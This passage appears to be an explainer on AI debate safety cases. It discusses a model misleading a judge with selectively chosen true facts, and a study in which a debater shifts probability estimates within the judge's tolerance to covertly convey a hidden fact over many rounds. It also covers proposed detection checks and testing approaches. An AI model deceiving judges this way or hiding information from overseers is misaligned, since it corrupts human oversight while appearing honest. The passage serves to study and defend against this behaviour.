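The safety case measures honesty by whether answers are correct, but a model can mislead people without giving a wrong answer. For example, a model correctly arguing that a program is safe could choose true facts that also make a competitor look bad. The judge would reach the right verdict but come away with a biased view of the competitor, which nobody had debated.

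*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this possibility in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. Alice reports a series of probabilities, and the judge overrules a disputed one only if its error exceeds a tolerance. Alice can therefore shift her estimates slightly to send information about an unrelated hidden fact without losing the debate.

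The amount of information grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. If she halves the shift, each round carries a quarter as much information, but she can convey the same total over four times as many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds. These checks limit the strategy but give the judge more work, and they don't guarantee that the debate carries no hidden information.

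Their result shows that the rules allow such behavior, not that trained models do it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their debates about a finished paper might miss statements that are true but misleading. Testing for the behavior would require giving debaters a hidden aim and measuring whether judges' opinions on an undebated question change, even when the judges reach correct verdicts.
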